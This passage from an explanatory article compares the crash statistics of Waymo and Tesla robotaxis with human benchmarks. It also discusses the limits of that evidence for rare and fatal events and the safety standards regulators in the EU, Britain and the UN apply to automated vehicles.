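The comparison with medicine is also weaker than it looks. A drug doesn't change after approval, so evidence from each new patient adds to the old, but a learned driving policy may have changed a month later. Until someone can show how much of the evidence carries over, Mobileye has the stronger argument on this point. But Mobileye's proof needs statistics too, to establish how often its assumptions about brakes, sensors and other drivers are false.

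### What 50 million driverless miles show

The best independent comparison so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, covering July 2021 to December 2024. It compares only Waymo with human drivers, because no other company published its mileage.

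The researchers' main problem was that companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report even substantial damage. One reported incident was a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 977 incidents. They read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, counting "maybe" as yes. Of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and a usable description, 159 met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

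| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than the human drivers did, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each area gives 3.84 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 67% lower than that.

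The crash rate for Austin is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. With two crashes in about half a million miles, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

Waymo's measured advantage over human drivers in San Francisco depends heavily on the human benchmark. In the IIHS comparison, Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo, which drove mostly in the city itself, with human drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland. Those drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's own benchmark puts the human rate at 6.71, because it gives more weight to the streets where Waymo's cars drive and adds an estimate for unreported crashes. Most of the fivefold difference comes from the choice of streets. Dense streets are more dangerous for everyone, so the IIHS comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco.

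Other limits of the comparison favour Waymo. The cars in 31 of the 64 crashes had no one on board, so fewer people could be hurt. This still affects the statistics, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But empty cars can't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes when all severities are counted. The human benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues stress that a crash rate below this benchmark doesn't make a car "safe".

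The study also allows a rough estimate of how many crashes would remain if Waymo's cars never caused one. The researchers judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. A car that avoided those ten but otherwise had the same record would still have been in 54. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times. Their rate of rear-ending others was 91% below the human rate. Their rate of being rear-ended was 40% below it, but that reduction could be due to chance. This is the pattern one would expect from cars that follow RSS-like rules among human drivers, although it doesn't show which part of Waymo's system is responsible.

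### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Waymo's own figures now cover 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. They are for surface streets only.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The company compiles these numbers itself, but it takes the crashes from its reports to NHTSA and publishes the data for others to check. The adjustment for unreported human crashes affects only the first row. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Empty cars can't account for most of the improvement, because airbag deployments don't depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo car, and they fell by just as much as injuries. In Austin, where the cars have covered 21 million miles,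 reported injuries are 84% below the benchmark.

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. They are down by 48%, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections.

Tesla's robotaxis have a much shorter record. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with a human safety monitor in each car. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counted 14 crashes in the company's reports to NHTSA. Fortune (2026) estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles, or one crash per 57,000 miles.

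Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. In July it said its unsupervised cars had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). But the reports to NHTSA list crashes from that period. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter analysis of those reports, counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. That makes 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles, or about 12 per million.

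Tesla's rate of 12 per million can't be compared directly with the human rate of 4.06, because it includes crashes that a person might never report. In the IIHS study, only 17% of the reported driverless Waymo crashes were ones that a reasonable person would report to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, its rate would be about 2 per million, half the human rate, whereas counting every reported crash would make it three times the human rate. The true figure lies somewhere between, but nobody has yet classified Tesla's reports in the same way.

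A comparison of raw reports is less favourable to Tesla. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study, or 7.4 per million miles. Tesla's rate is higher, even though NHTSA had by then raised the damage threshold for reporting a crash, which should have lowered the rate.

Tesla's crashes per mile have probably fallen, if the two mileage figures count the same thing, although Motorhead says that crashes have risen faster than mileage. At most nine crashes happened in about the first 380,000 miles, and at least 15 in the next 1.6 million. Remote driving is a clearer concern. In five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes, counting those with and without monitors, a remote operator had taken control, usually after the car had stopped or could not go on. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes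 such a crash.

Tesla's newer Cybercab service had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. We can't calculate a crash rate from that count without the number of miles driven.

### Deaths and rare situations

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in crashes of Waymo's driverless cars over 50 million miles. In their data, human drivers on the same kinds of roads had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had 1.1 on average, with a 33% chance of having none. The absence of deaths was therefore weak evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

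Waymo's 271 million miles up to June 2026 are nearly the distance Kalra and Paddock called for, but their figure was for a fleet with no deaths. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 expected of human drivers. If none of the three was fatal, the fatal crash rate is below 1.1 per 100 million miles with 95% confidence, which is half the human rate in the IIHS data. If all three were fatal, the upper limit rises to 2.9, which is above the human rate.

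A 95% reduction in the combined category makes fewer deaths likely, since serious injuries and deaths tend to have the same causes among human drivers. But it is unknown whether the ratio of serious injuries to deaths is the same for machines. For example, a car that almost never made a mistake at low speed but occasionally failed to see a stationary lorry at high speed would have few serious injuries for each death. The evidence is also far too limited to test Mobileye's target of one death per 30 billion miles.

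Safety is even harder to demonstrate in rare situations. Suppose a certain hazard arises once in 10 million miles. Waymo's cars would have met it about 27 times. Even if they handled it correctly every time, the 3/p rule would show only that they fail in fewer than 3/27, or 11%, of cases. A hazard that arises once in a billion miles has probably not appeared yet. Good overall rates can also hide a specific weakness that seldom leads to a crash, such as the one behind the school-bus violations. And the rates don't apply to conditions outside the data. Waymo notes that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, and it doesn't yet have enough motorway miles for a comparison.

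### The standard regulators set

Regulators don't require proof that a car will never crash. The international standard ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues complained that a car could satisfy such rules and still crash because of a bad decision. A newer standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun blinding a camera or a planner misjudging a merge.

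ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the known hazardous ones and search for unknown ones until the residual risk is no longer unreasonable. "Unreasonable" means unacceptable by society's moral standards in the given context, and developers have to justify a specific limit themselves. Waymo also defines the main goal of its safety case, the structured argument it uses to justify each deployment, as the absence of unreasonable risk.

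The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles give one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, which is a hundred times less strict than Mobileye's target. At 30 mph, demonstrating that rate still takes about 900 million miles without a death, so a manufacturer can't demonstrate it by test-driving before approval.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall. The Act defines driving "safely" as driving to an acceptably safe standard, and driving "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so it explicitly accepts some residual risk, even of breaking the law. In 2025, the government set a target of putting the Act fully into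 effect in the second half of 2027.

Careful and competent drivers are a stricter benchmark than the average driver in the IIHS study, because that average includes drunk and distracted driving. No crash rate exists for careful and competent drivers. Waymo has compared its software in simulation with a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the hazard, but says it cannot calculate a road crash rate for that model because nobody knows how many miles people drive unimpaired and attentive. A British regulator will have to rely largely on simulations, tests and the manufacturer's safety case to judge whether a vehicle meets the careful and competent standard.

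UN Regulation 157, which has covered automated lane-keeping on motorways since 2021, comes closest to a hard guarantee in its wording, which says the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Like RSS, this rule covers only crashes that the car causes and doesn't allow even a small number of them. But the regulation uses a model of a skilled human driver to determine which collisions are preventable, and authorities check compliance through audits, track tests and road tests, without requiring a mathematical proof. The broader UN rules for other automated driving systems use the familiar standard of freedom from unreasonable risk. They require a safety case before approval and monitoring and reporting afterwards, because some failures will appear only once the cars are in use.
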